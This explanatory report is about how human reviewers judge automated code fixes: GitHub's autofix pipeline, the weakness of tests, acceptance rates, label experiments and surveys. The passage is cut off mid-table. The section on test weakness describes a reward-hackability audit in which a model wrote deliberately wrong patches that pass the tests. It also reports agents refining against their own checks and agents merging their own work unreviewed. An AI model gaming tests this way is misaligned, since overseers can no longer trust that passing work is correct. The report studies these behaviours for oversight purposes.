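# Human review of automated fixes: how far reviewers trust them and how that trust is measured

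## What automated remediation is and what a reviewer decides

Automated remediation is software that produces a corrective action, or fix, for a detected fault and either proposes it to a person or applies it directly. The fix may be a patch to source code, an update to a library the program depends on, a recovery step during an outage, or a retraining run that removes a bad behaviour from an AI model. Research on fixing source code is called automated program repair, and for a long time it stayed mostly in laboratories. *What Can Program Repair Learn From Code Review?* (Endres, Reiter and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 253 papers and identified only a few industrial deployments. Large language models have since moved program repair into ordinary products. By 2026 the code-hosting companies GitHub and GitLab both offered agents that write fixes for security faults.

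Reviewing the fixes has become the slow part of automated remediation. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports an ArmorCode survey of 200 senior security and technology leaders, in which 40% said their biggest problem in software security was the amount of AI-written code that people still have to review. That workload makes it tempting to review less, but whether a team can safely do so depends on how well a reviewer's approval indicates that a fix is sound. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may have an excellent tool or may have stopped looking, and the approvals alone don't show which.

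### One fix, from alert to rollback

GitHub's Agentic Autofix is a convenient example because GitHub has documented most of its steps. GitHub released it in public preview in July 2026. By December, according to Help Net Security, it could propose changes for faults found by GitHub's own scanners or supported partner tools.

Suppose a developer writes a search page that inserts whatever a visitor types directly into a database query. A visitor can then alter the query by typing SQL code instead of a search term, which is called SQL injection. A scanner such as CodeQL builds a model of the page's code and searches it for patterns that tend to indicate a vulnerability. In this case, it finds one and raises an alert.

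Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, starts generating a fix when someone assigns it the alert. It explores related files across the codebase and drafts a change, which typically takes two to four minutes, according to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026). For the search page, the usual fix is a parameterized query, which makes the database treat the search term only as data. The older Copilot Autofix, which GitHub still offers, uses less context. GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* lists its input as the alert, the help text for that type of alert, short snippets around the flagged places and roughly the first ten lines of each file involved.

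The agent then reruns CodeQL to check whether the alert is gone, and redrafts the fix if it isn't. Marcelo Oliveira, a vice president of product management at GitHub, says in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* that the agent also reruns the project's own tests. GitHub's July announcement mentions only the CodeQL rerun, so the claim about tests rests on his word. The CodeQL rerun shows that the suspicious pattern is gone, but deleting the whole search page would also remove it. Passing the tests shows that the program still does the things its developers wrote tests for.

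The scanner's check also has gaps. The agent validates fixes with CodeQL's standard queries, so it cannot confirm a fix for an alert that came from a customer's custom query or from the extended security set. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* does not guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from third-party tools. The security company Legit Security makes a similar distinction in its product, which updates vulnerable open-source libraries. A rescan confirms that the new version removes the vulnerability, but if moving to a new major version also requires changes to the customer's code, only an AI assesses those changes. The company says it marks the difference for the reviewer, according to Help Net Security's *Legit Security extends automated fixes to vulnerable open-source dependencies* (2026).

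The agent then proposes its fix as a draft pull request, a set of changes that someone can inspect line by line before merging them into the main code. The pull request includes a summary, an explanation of why the change closes the alert, and the validation steps. *Automate remediation with ready-to-merge AI code fixes* (2026) announced GitLab's equivalent for general use in April. GitLab's version adds a confidence score. Other remediation software applies the fix directly, without proposing it first, which makes sense for tasks such as restarting a crashed service at night.

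A human then reviews the fix. Oliveira says that GitHub is responsible for the quality of the fixes it suggests and that "customers decide what gets merged". The reviewer can merge the pull request, close it, or leave a comment asking the agent for changes. A request for changes counts as a rejection of that version.

A reviewer's single decision to merge a pull request can cover many fixes. GitHub's *Remediate Code Quality findings with agentic autofix* (2026) describes how a user can select up to 25 code-quality findings and assign them to Copilot in one action. The agent then works through them on a branch and opens a pull request. If one fix in twenty were wrong and the errors were independent, a pull request with 25 fixes would contain at least one wrong fix about 72% of the time.

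Rollback is the last stage, used when a merged change turns out to be wrong. Restoring the old code is usually quick, but the change may already have had effects that a revert cannot undo. The security firm Wiz (2026) describes such a case at the data company Snowflake, which on 18 June 2026 merged a change that let outsiders run commands inside its build automation. GitHub's scanner had analysed the vulnerable file and raised no alert. Five days after the merge, an automated testing agent run by Wiz found the vulnerability and used it to obtain a login token for Snowflake's internal issue tracker. Snowflake restored the safe code the same day, but it also had to replace the token and search its audit logs to establish that nobody else had got in. Wiz acknowledged in a correction that it is unclear whether an AI tool helped write the flawed change, so the case does not count as a bad automated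 fix. It still shows that a clean scan does not prove a change is safe and that restoring the old code may not be enough.

### Where the person stands

A reviewer's job varies between systems. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves each fix before it takes effect. GitHub, for example, requires a developer to explicitly accept every Copilot Autofix suggestion. This means a wrong fix can get in only if someone approves it, but it also delays correct fixes until someone has time to review them.

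A looser arrangement lets a person veto or undo the fix. The fix takes effect on its own, perhaps after a delay, and stays unless someone objects. Because silence counts as acceptance, the record doesn't show whether a silent reviewer agreed with the fix or never looked at it. The protection this gives depends on how quickly someone notices a fault and how much of the damage can be reversed. In Snowflake's case, a token leaked within five days.

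Alternatively, fixes may go in without individual review, and a person later audits a sample of them. An audit can estimate how often the tool is wrong, but it does little about wrong fixes outside the sample. If 50 fixes in 1,000 are wrong and an auditor inspects 100 at random, the sample will contain about five of the wrong ones, and the other 45 or so will stay in the code unless the result prompts a wider search. GitHub does something similar in its own quality testing, where staff spot-check many of the suggestions that have passed the automatic tests.

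GitHub, GitLab and Legit Security all describe a process in which fixes are approved before merging. In practice, a team can go from reviewing every fix to auditing a sample without changing a setting. For example, a reviewer who opens a pull request with 25 fixes, reads four closely and merges all 25 has formally approved every fix but audited only four.

### Why passing the tests does not make a fix correct

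A software test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A fix that passes all the available tests is called plausible. It may still be wrong, because the tests cover only the cases their writers thought of.

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how a function named `escape()` formats its output. A second function, `urlize()`, takes that output and reverses the formatting before it processes web addresses. Django's developers changed both functions, but the repair agent Trae changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still tried to reverse the old format. Trae's fix passed every test because the tests checked only what `escape()` returned. A human reviewer would also have had trouble catching the error, since every line Trae wrote was fine and the error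 was in a function it hadn't changed.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways that tests miss wrong fixes. One is a coverage gap, as in the Django case, where no test runs the affected code. The other is a semantic blind spot, where a test runs the code but accepts a result that is only superficially right.

Most measurements of the problem use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks built from real issues in open-source Python projects. Each task includes the developers' own fix, which serves as a reference, and the tests they wrote for it. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, published in June, Rajan (2026) sampled 50 of these tasks and dropped one whose reference fix could not run properly. For each of the remaining 49, he had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, write patches that were meant to be wrong but pass the tests. He then ran the project's real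 tests on every patch inside an isolated container. A wrong patch passed on nine tasks at the first attempt. After two more rounds, in which the model could use the logs of its failures, wrong patches had passed on 14 of the 49 tasks, which Rajan reports as 28.5%.

The container runs verified that the patches pass the tests, but the only basis for calling them wrong is that the model was instructed to write wrong patches. Rajan describes no separate check. All the vulnerable tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Most importantly, the audit measures how weak the tests are against someone trying to beat them, and Rajan says that it does not measure how often a deployed model would produce such a patch. He looks for evidence on that question in the public records of 134 model submissions, which solved the vulnerable tasks 14 percentage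 points more often than the robust ones at the same human-rated difficulty. This is suggestive, but all 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, and the 14 vulnerable ones may be easier in some way that the difficulty ratings miss.

Li and colleagues studied the same question by making small changes to the reference fixes. In 77% of tasks, at least one altered version passed. The higher figure is unsurprising because they tried many kinds of alteration and counted a task if even one altered version passed.

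Stronger tests also reject some patches that agents wrote as genuine attempts at a fix, though the share varies widely between studies. When Li and colleagues added stronger tests, the success rates of the ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The strengthened tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, about a fifth. New tests in *SWE-Proof* (2026) rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed all the earlier tests. The estimates differ partly because the studies used different tests. A test that distinguishes an agent's patch from the developers' patch proves that the two behave differently, but the agent's patch may still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 77 patches that behaved suspiciously unlike the reference patch. The human reviewers judged 22 incorrect and four correct,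 and could not decide on the other 51.

An agent that revises its work until the checks pass also makes those checks less informative. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, in which 229 patches passed a set of machine-written tests and 50 of those (21.8%) failed a withheld evaluation. After the model refined its patches against the machine-written tests, 251 passed them and 64 of those (25.5%) failed the withheld evaluation. Agentic Autofix also iterates against its own checks, but nobody has published the equivalent numbers for it.

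Tests can also fail on correct fixes. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to cover the gaps he had found, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. A failing test is therefore weak grounds for rejecting a fix until someone has checked the test.

Ground truth for a fix is the best available independent verdict on whether it is correct, and that verdict is sometimes unreliable. Wu and colleagues report an experiment on classical repair tools, which predate patches written by language models. In it, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on 118. Endres and colleagues cite a re-examination of 187 patches that researchers had informally judged correct, which found that 35 were wrong. Any rate that depends on ground truth is therefore uncertain too.

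### The four outcomes of a verdict

Once there is a ground truth, a verdict can turn out in four ways. The reviewer accepts a correct fix, rejects a wrong one, accepts a wrong one (over-reliance) or rejects a correct one (under-reliance). Four rates summarise a pile of such verdicts:

- The **error rate** is the share of proposed fixes that are wrong. It belongs to the tool, before any human has looked.
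- The **acceptance rate** is the share of proposed fixes that the reviewer approves.
- The **catch rate** is the share of wrong fixes that the reviewer rejects.
- The **false-rejection rate** is the share of correct fixes that the reviewer rejects.

The catch rate is the share of wrong fixes that a reviewer rejects, so a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. It is informative only alongside the false-rejection rate, the share of correct fixes that the reviewer rejects. The difference between the two rates reflects the reviewer's discrimination, the ability to treat right and wrong fixes differently.

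Suppose a tool proposes 1,000 fixes and 50 of them are wrong, so its error rate is 5%. Each of two reviewers checks all 1,000 fixes.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes rejected (of 50) | 30 | 3 |
| Correct fixes rejected (of 950) | 38 | 65 |
| All rejections | 68 | 68 |
| Acceptance rate | 93.2% | 93.2% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 6% |
| False-rejection rate | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Wrong fixes let through | 20 | 47 |

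Both reviewers accept 932 fixes, so a manager who saw only the merge log could not tell them apart. But A accepts 20 wrong fixes and B accepts 47. The 68 fixes B rejected include 65 correct ones and only 3 wrong ones. Rejecting 68 fixes at random would catch 3.4 wrong ones on average, so B's reading of the code added nothing. Before review, 5% of the fixes were wrong, compared with 5.04% of those B accepted and 2.1% of those A accepted.

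The reason is simple algebra. Write $e$ for the error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-rejection rate. The acceptance rate is then

$$a = 1 - ec - (1 - e)f.$$

Knowing both $a$ and $e$ still leaves one equation with two unknowns. An acceptance rate of 93.2% on this pile could come from a reviewer who catches all 50 wrong fixes and rejects 18 correct ones, or from one who catches none and rejects 68 correct ones. Telling these reviewers apart requires ground truth on at least some of the fixes.

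None of these rates measures trust, although people often use the word for all of them. Psychologists often define trust as a willingness to accept risk, as Endres and colleagues note, and studies of reviewers approach it in different ways. Stated trust is how willing a reviewer says they are to depend on the tool, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is whether the reviewer acts on the tool's output. Acceptance is narrower and means a recorded approval of one particular fix. These can easily differ. For example, a developer may rate the tool two out of seven on a questionnaire and merge its pull request the same afternoon because the release is due. Checking whether any of them matches the tool's actual error rate takes data on the fixes as well as on the reviewer.

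## When reviewers accept automated fixes

Published acceptance rates for automated code changes range from 5% to more than 90%. Some tools write better fixes than others, but the rates also measure different things. One is based on what engineers said they would do with ten example fixes. Another covers pull requests across public GitHub, including many that no second person reviewed.

### Acceptance at Facebook and Bloomberg

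Large companies published acceptance rates well before language models became the main approach to program repair. Facebook's Getafix, described in 2019, learned patterns from engineers' past corrections and used them to suggest fixes for warnings from automatic code checkers. For one class of warning, engineers accepted 42% of its fixes exactly as written. That rate excludes cases where engineers read a suggestion and then wrote an equivalent fix themselves, so it understates how often Getafix suggested the right kind of fix. It also doesn't measure how many accepted fixes were correct.

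In *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg*, Williams, Mechtaev and colleagues (2023) put the acceptance rates from earlier industrial studies at around 42–50%. They wanted to raise that rate with B-Assist, a tool that the financial data company Bloomberg built with University College London. B-Assist suggests fixes in an engineer's open pull request. Each time the engineer adds code, Bloomberg's build system runs checking and repair tools. B-Assist keeps the fixes on or near the lines the engineer has just changed and posts them as comments that the engineer can accept with one click.

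The headline acceptance rate of 74.56% comes from interviews, not from a record of what engineers did with B-Assist in their daily work. The researchers showed ten fixes to 11 engineers and asked how they would respond if each one appeared on their own pull request. Only three of the fixes dealt with faults that already existed in Bloomberg's code. The researchers created four others by planting faults in working code and wrote the last three examples from scratch.

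With so few people, the answers are easier to judge as counts:

| Type of fix | Accept | Edit, then accept | Fix it their own way | Ignore or reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (two fixes) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dependency management (two fixes) | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modernising old code | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Readability | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Best practice | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Performance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
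| Changing a function's definition | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Removing dead code | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The engineers accepted 82 of the 110 suggestions, including ten they would edit first. They accepted every formatting and dependency fix, which are the easiest to check. They accepted only 38 of 66 suggestions (58%) for the other six fixes, so the overall acceptance rate would have been much lower with fewer formatting fixes in the sample.

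All 11 engineers rated the dead-code fix, which removed code that never runs, useful or very useful, but eight said they would deal with the problem in their own way. An acceptance rate counts those eight responses as failures, although the tool had pointed the engineers to a problem they wanted to fix.

Williams and colleagues contrast B-Assist with another Bloomberg tool, which automatically opened new pull requests to remove old feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off). Engineers accepted only 5–8% of those requests. The researchers attribute this to the requests arriving out of context and without regard to who knew the code. Their earlier survey of 34 engineers is consistent with that explanation: 36% wanted fixes only inside an existing pull request, and 12% were happy to receive them as new pull requests. But the two tools also proposed different kinds of change,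 and the 5–8% is based on real decisions, whereas B-Assist's 74.56% is based on hypothetical ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from where the fixes appeared. Bloomberg offered B-Assist to all its teams in October 2023. Eight teams adopted it in the first week and accepted several suggestions, which is too little data to calculate an acceptance rate.

### Merge rates for bots and agents

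Dependency bots open a pull request when a library that a project uses has a newer or safer version. The best known is GitHub's Dependabot, which shows a compatibility score on some of its requests. The score is the percentage of test runs in other public projects that passed after the same update. Even a score of 95% doesn't account for how this project uses the library, and the other projects' tests may never run the code that changed.

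A dependency bot's merge rate is also hard to interpret. Dependabot closes its own pull request when a newer version of the library replaces the one it proposed, so a request may go unmerged without anyone rejecting it. Other requests may be merged automatically because the tests passed.

The same difficulty affects the newer figures for AI coding agents. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, from 2026, tallies pull requests that agents opened on public GitHub. Claude Code had the highest merge rate, at 91.5%, followed by Amazon Q Developer (88.3%), OpenAI Codex (87.1%) and GitHub Copilot (80.5%). The rates were lower for Cursor (66.4%), Devin (61.3%) and Jules (43.3%). These rates cover every kind of change, so they are not acceptance rates for fixes. For some agents, Amplifying has to infer authorship from public signals, such as a note the agent adds about its involvement, and the counts for those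 agents can vary by 30 to 40% between runs.

This isn't a ranking of quality. Amplifying warns that a high merge rate combined with a low review rate means that the agent is merging its own work. In a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from more established projects, Amplifying found that 54.5% had no human reviewer, so those merges aren't evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The figure somewhat overstates the lack of human attention, because Amplifying counts only reviewers on GitHub other than the request's author. A developer who asked an agent for a change, read it carefully in an editor and merged it alone would appear as "no human reviewer".

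*Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, an article in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reports a 2026 benchmark of 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. The benchmark is by LinearB, which sells software for measuring development teams. The best-performing organisations merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. The weaker organisations merged 37% of agents' pull requests.

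The gap between strong and weak organisations (42 percentage points) was much larger than the gap between agents and people in the strong ones (13 points). The organisation that receives an agent's request seems to matter a great deal, although organisations may also give their agents different work. Agents' requests waited more than five times as long for review as other requests did, and any request still waiting after 30 days counts as unmerged, so a team with a long queue can have a low merge rate even if it rejects few requests.

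Merge rates by type of task are scarcer. The closest figures come from *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) by Kodus, which works on AI code review, so this is vendor data as well. Of the 180,739 suggestions it covers, 33% became code. The rate was 38.2% for performance problems and 34.5% for bugs, and types differed by at most seven points. At Bloomberg, acceptance ranged from 3 out of 11 for the dead-code fix to 100% for formatting. The two results are compatible because Kodus averaged over 100,000 suggestions about bugs, while most rows in Bloomberg's table describe a single fix. Broad categories may predict acceptance poorly even if acceptance differs a lot between individual fixes.

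### Whether the label changes the verdict

To learn why reviewers accept a fix, researchers have to vary one factor at a time, because merge rates can't show the reason. They have most often varied whether the fix appears to come from a person or a machine.

Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, found that programmers were much more willing to use repairs attributed to a person than repairs attributed to an automated tool. They showed 51 programmers, who had about eight years of experience on average, five repairs to C programs, with the old and repaired code side by side. Some participants heard that the repairs came from "Bill", an experienced programmer who worked for a local government contractor. Others heard a description of GenProg, an early repair tool that inserts, deletes and replaces lines of code until the program passes its tests. Participants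 would have used about 76% of Bill's repairs and 41% of GenProg's. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, they rated Bill's repairs 5.0 and GenProg's just under 4.0.

The name alone can't explain that gap, because people wrote the repairs in the Bill condition and GenProg produced those in the GenProg condition. GenProg's code often looks strange to programmers because it only has to pass the tests. Participants may have disliked the code itself, since they made 81 negative comments about the transparency of GenProg's repairs and 53 about the transparency of the human ones.

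The experiment also doesn't show that participants were wrong to reject so many of GenProg's repairs. Alarcon and colleagues call all the repairs reliable because they closely matched earlier GenProg patches that experts had rated as correct or at least viable, but a viable patch can still be wrong.

An earlier experiment by Ryan and colleagues (2019) kept the code the same. According to Alarcon and colleagues, GenProg had made every repair, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Trust in the supposed human fell after participants saw the repairs, while trust in GenProg stayed about the same. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that people expect natural-looking code from a human programmer, but not from a machine, and are disappointed when the human's code looks odd.

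Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, more cleanly separated the effect of a patch's stated author from the effect of its code. They asked ten computer science students to review six patches each for jFreeChart, an open-source program for drawing charts. A repair tool had written a third of the patches and people had written the rest. For each student, the researchers randomly credited three patches to a tool called jGenProg and three to an invented human, regardless of who had written them. The students could look through the whole codebase before accepting or rejecting each patch, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

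The label made no significant difference to how often the students accepted a patch, how accurate they were or how long they took. They were 8% less likely to accept patches with a human label, but with only 60 verdicts, that is a difference of two or three patches. A study this small could easily miss a difference of 20 percentage points, so it doesn't show that labels have no effect.

The students did spend more effort on the surrounding code when they thought a human had written the patch, and more on the tests when they thought a machine had. Focusing on the tests could help reviewers of automated fixes notice that an important case is missing, but it could hurt the review if they only confirm that the tests pass, since the tool has already checked that.

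The studies disagree most clearly about inexperienced programmers. Bertram and colleagues cite Ryan's experiment as evidence that inexperienced programmers trust automated repairs more than human ones, and that experts are less accepting of automated repairs. The students in their own study partly fit this pattern. They rated patches labeled as machine-written higher for overall quality and were more comfortable giving a machine a critical task, but they rated patches labeled as human-written as more readable and better in style. Alarcon's participants, who had nearly twice as much experience, preferred the human on every measure.

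Experience could explain the reversal. However, Bertram and colleagues had no experienced group for comparison, and Alarcon and colleagues changed the code along with the label, so the evidence comes mainly from Ryan's experiment. All of these results are also several years old. They concern GenProg and similar tools, whose code often looked unnatural, and reviewers who had rarely encountered a machine that could program. Current coding agents write code that looks much more like a person's, so the label may now have a different effect.

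*A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues, 2020) describes Repairnator as a bot that watches for programs that fail their automatic tests and tries to repair them. The Repairnator team submitted some of the bot's patches to real projects under a human name, which kept maintainers from dismissing a patch because a bot had written it. But measuring the effect of the name would require also submitting comparable patches under the bot's name and comparing the two acceptance rates.

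### How many fixes, how large, and how long a wait

Reviewers also have limited patience. For *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair*, Noller and Gao (2021) surveyed software practitioners in June 2021 about what would make them trust an automated fix. They analysed 103 responses, most of them from contacts at companies. They also recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, but only 34 of those 134 responses were usable. Many of the unusable ones were about annual percentage rates, which share the abbreviation APR with automated program repair.

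Among the 103 practitioners, 72% would review no more than five candidate fixes before losing trust or interest, and another 22% would review up to ten. Of the Bloomberg engineers who answered a similar question about a pull request with about 100 changed lines, 32% wanted at most five suggestions and another 32% wanted at most ten.

That limit would have been a problem for the tools of the time. Noller and Gao ran five of them on 60 real faults in open-source C programs, allowing an hour for each attempt, and checked whether the first ten candidates included a correct fix. When the tools had to find the fault themselves, Fix2Fit produced plausible fixes for the most faults, 14, but its first ten candidates included a correct fix for only two of them. A reviewer who rejected all ten candidates would have been right for the other 12. GenProg produced plausible fixes for six faults and correct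 ones for none.

Current agents usually submit one fix for a problem instead of a list of candidates, so reviewers no longer have to search through several. The number of fixes still matters when one pull request combines fixes for different problems. GitHub's agent can combine up to 25.

There is less evidence about how the size of a fix affects acceptance. One engineer at Bloomberg wanted direct fixes for minor issues and a written warning for anything more extensive, which is sensible but only one opinion. In Alarcon's experiment, one of the human repairs made only a tiny change, and everyone who saw it without comments at the top of the file said they would use it. Alarcon and colleagues attributed this to the small size of the change and dropped the repair from their analysis. But only 35% of the participants who saw the same repair with comments would use it, so size may not explain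 the result. With roughly a dozen people in each group, chance may have played a part.

The size of changes may also contribute to the gap in merge rates between agents and people. LinearB found that large changes made with AI were 2.6 times as big as large changes made without it. If reviewers are slower to approve big changes from anyone, some of their apparent reluctance to accept AI code is reluctance to read long pull requests.

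Practitioners say they want explanations. In Noller and Gao's survey, 93% said additional test cases would increase their trust in a fix, and 76% said the same about seeing how much of the code the tests had run. The engineers who tried B-Assist most often asked for the reason behind each change and the name of the tool that produced it. When engineers in the interviews declined a fix, it was usually because they found it unclear. Relevance was less of a problem.

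These are preferences, though, and a reviewer who asks for an explanation may not decide differently after getting one. Alarcon's experiment tested this in a simple way, by adding comments at the top of the code in half of the conditions. The comments had no significant effect on trust or on willingness to use the repair. This suggests that developers' requests for explanations are poor evidence of how much explanations would change acceptance. Explanations may still be useful, since a short comment is a weak form of explanation and a study of 51 people could miss a modest effect.

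The wait for a fix was another concern in 2021. In Noller and Gao's survey, 63% of practitioners would not wait more than an hour for a tool to produce a fix, and 72% of those would not wait more than half an hour. This is understandable, since 82% said they usually fixed a bug themselves within two hours. GitHub's agent now needs only minutes to produce a fix, and the longer wait is for review. According to ETN's report on the LinearB data, a main reason is lack of ownership. When an agent works independently, nobody may be responsible for seeing its pull request through.

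### What developers say and what they do

Surveys suggest that reviewers who say they distrust AI code do not always check it, but the most quoted figures exaggerate this gap between stated trust and behavior.

For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 people, nearly all of them software developers, in October 2025. Sonar reports that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, and only 48% always checked their AI-assisted code before committing it to the project's shared history. Sonar sells software for checking code, so it benefits from the message that developers check too little. In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, Sonar thanks members of its user community for taking part, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

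Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, and Sonar counted only those who completely agreed. The 96% therefore includes people who somewhat agreed that they trusted AI code, and the 52% who didn't "always" check it includes people who somewhat agreed that they did and who may check nearly everything. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* misreported this in its headline as nearly half of developers not checking AI-generated code.

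In Sonar's survey, 96% of respondents lacked full trust in AI code and 52% didn't always check it, so at least 48% must belong to both groups. They aren't necessarily being careless. Many respondents used AI for prototypes and experiments, where a mistake does little harm, and a developer who distrusts AI code in general can reasonably skip the check on a throwaway script. Skipping the check on important code would be more worrying, but Sonar's two percentages don't measure how common that is.

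Sonar's question also has limited relevance to the review of automated fixes, because it concerns developers checking code they produced with AI themselves, and their behavior is self-reported. Only 28% of the respondents who used AI agents had them patch security vulnerabilities, the least common use that Sonar reports.

The share of developers who say they review code carefully is higher or lower in other surveys, depending on the wording. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* describes a survey by the Linux Foundation, which does not have Sonar's commercial interest in code checking. In that survey, 61% said they reviewed code in detail before submitting it. ITPro cites a 2025 survey by the software company Cloudsmith in which 67% said they actively reviewed code before deployment.

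LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, got the highest figure. Inc. Russia reports that LeadDev surveyed 377 specialists in the US and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, and that 82% said people at their companies still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code. This is compatible with Sonar's 48%, because Sonar asked whether respondents always checked their own code, while LeadDev asked whether colleagues reviewed most of the company's. A company can review most of its AI-written code even if many of its developers don't always check their own.

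Answers to LeadDev's other questions suggest that "review" can mean different levels of scrutiny. According to Inc. Russia, 58% of respondents understood only the general intent of AI-written code, and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed the automated tests. Only 26% were confident that they understood AI code as well as human-written code. A reviewer who understands only the general intent could well approve a fix like the Django one described earlier, whose general intent was fine.

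Lack of effort is only part of the difficulty. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, compared with 27% who said it took less. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), which draws on a separate survey, also says that bugs are harder to spot in polished code. Many developers therefore know that the code can mislead them, but approve it without fully understanding it.

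In the survey that Inc. Russia describes, only 22% of companies tracked the number of defects found after release, while 30% tracked their spending on AI models. Companies that don't track these defects can tell how many changes their reviewers accepted, but they have little information about how many of those changes were bad.

### Three ways for an acceptance rate to rise

Kodus reports that the share of its suggestions that became code rose from 25% to 48% in eight months. Developers have had less time to act on recent suggestions, but this lowers the rate for the latest months, so it doesn't explain the rise. The suggestions may have improved, but the rate would also have risen if developers had become less demanding or started applying suggestions without reading them.

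The formula for the acceptance rate can separate these possibilities if it includes attention. Let $r$ be the share of fixes that a reviewer actually reads, and suppose that the reviewer approves all the others. The other symbols mean what they did before, except that $c$ and $f$ now cover only the fixes the reviewer reads. The acceptance rate is

$$a = 1 - r\,[ec + (1 - e)f].$$

Suppose a team receives 1,000 fixes each quarter and its acceptance rate rises from 80% to 90%. The table gives three hypothetical explanations for the rise. In the second column, the tool has improved and the reviewer works exactly as before. In the third, the reviewer now rejects only the most obvious failures. In the last, the reviewer is as strict as before but reads only half of the fixes.

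| | Before | Better tool | Looser standards | Less attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixes proposed | 200 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong fixes rejected | 140 | 28 | 85 | 70 |
| Correct fixes rejected | 60 | 72 | 15 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong fixes accepted | 60 | 12 | 115 | 130 |

The number of wrong fixes that get through falls from 60 to 12 with the better tool, but rises from 60 to 130 when reviewers pay less attention.

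Loosening a standard doesn't necessarily let in more errors. Bloomberg's engineers would have rejected most of the dead-code fixes because they preferred to do the job their own way, and a team that relaxed that preference would accept more fixes. The hypothetical reviewer in the table did worse under the looser standard because they also accepted 55 more wrong fixes.

A rising acceptance rate may reflect both better fixes and weaker checking, because reviewers have less reason to read closely as a tool improves. To separate the two causes, a team needs to know whether some of the accepted fixes, as well as the rejected ones, were correct, and it needs a record of which fixes the reviewer opened and read.

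## Whether reviewers can tell right fixes from wrong ones

Few experiments have measured how often reviewers misjudge fixes already known to be right or wrong. Those with human reviewers mostly used students and pre-2025 repair tools. In these experiments, students picked correct patches only somewhat more often than chance, and most people who started from a wrong fix that passed the tests submitted a wrong fix themselves.

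### Choosing a patch for a vulnerability

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024), in *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, gave 72 master's students seven real vulnerabilities from open-source Java programs. For each vulnerability, the students saw four or five patches from different repair tools, 34 in all. Six of the seven tools were general-purpose, and the seventh, SeqTrans, was built for security. Every patch had passed the available tests, so the students had to judge the patches by reading the code.

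Three experts had already examined the patches and agreed that seven were correct, ten were partially correct (they closed the vulnerability but might break something else) and 17 were wrong. The students sorted every patch into the same three categories and also adopted one patch for each vulnerability.

Papotti and colleagues conclude that wrong patches are easier to recognise than correct ones, and that code review is therefore an effective filter. They report that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches and 24% of the correct ones. The 43% appears to be a mistake. Averaging their published counts across vulnerabilities reproduces the 24% exactly, but gives 64% for the wrong patches. (The counts also add up to 73 students, not 72.) Pooling all the verdicts gives these results:

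| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The students called most patches wrong, including 67% of the wrong ones and 56% of the correct ones, a difference of only 11 percentage points. If any answer other than "correct" counts as a rejection, the figures rise to 90% and 78%, so the difference hardly changes. The students caught wrong patches mainly because they were suspicious of everything. A team that relied on them as a filter would lose more than half of its correct fixes.

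The adoption figures look worse at first. Of 511 adoptions, 281 (55%) were of wrong patches, 81 of partially correct ones and 149 of correct ones. The published totals add up to 531, but one cell gives 28 where the counts for individual tools give 8, so the total here is corrected.

However, the students couldn't decline all the patches. They had to adopt one for each vulnerability, and for two vulnerabilities every patch was wrong. Those two account for 146 of the 281 wrong adoptions, which say nothing about the students' judgement. A third vulnerability had no fully correct patch either. The fairest test is therefore the other four, where a student who could recognise a correct patch was able to choose one:

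| Program | Correct patches on offer | Students who chose a correct one (of 73) | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaMelody | 1 of 4 | 45 | 18 |
| XStream | 1 of 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Cloud Foundry UAA | 2 of 5 | 30 | 29 |
| Apache Commons Compress | 3 of 5 | 43 | 44 |

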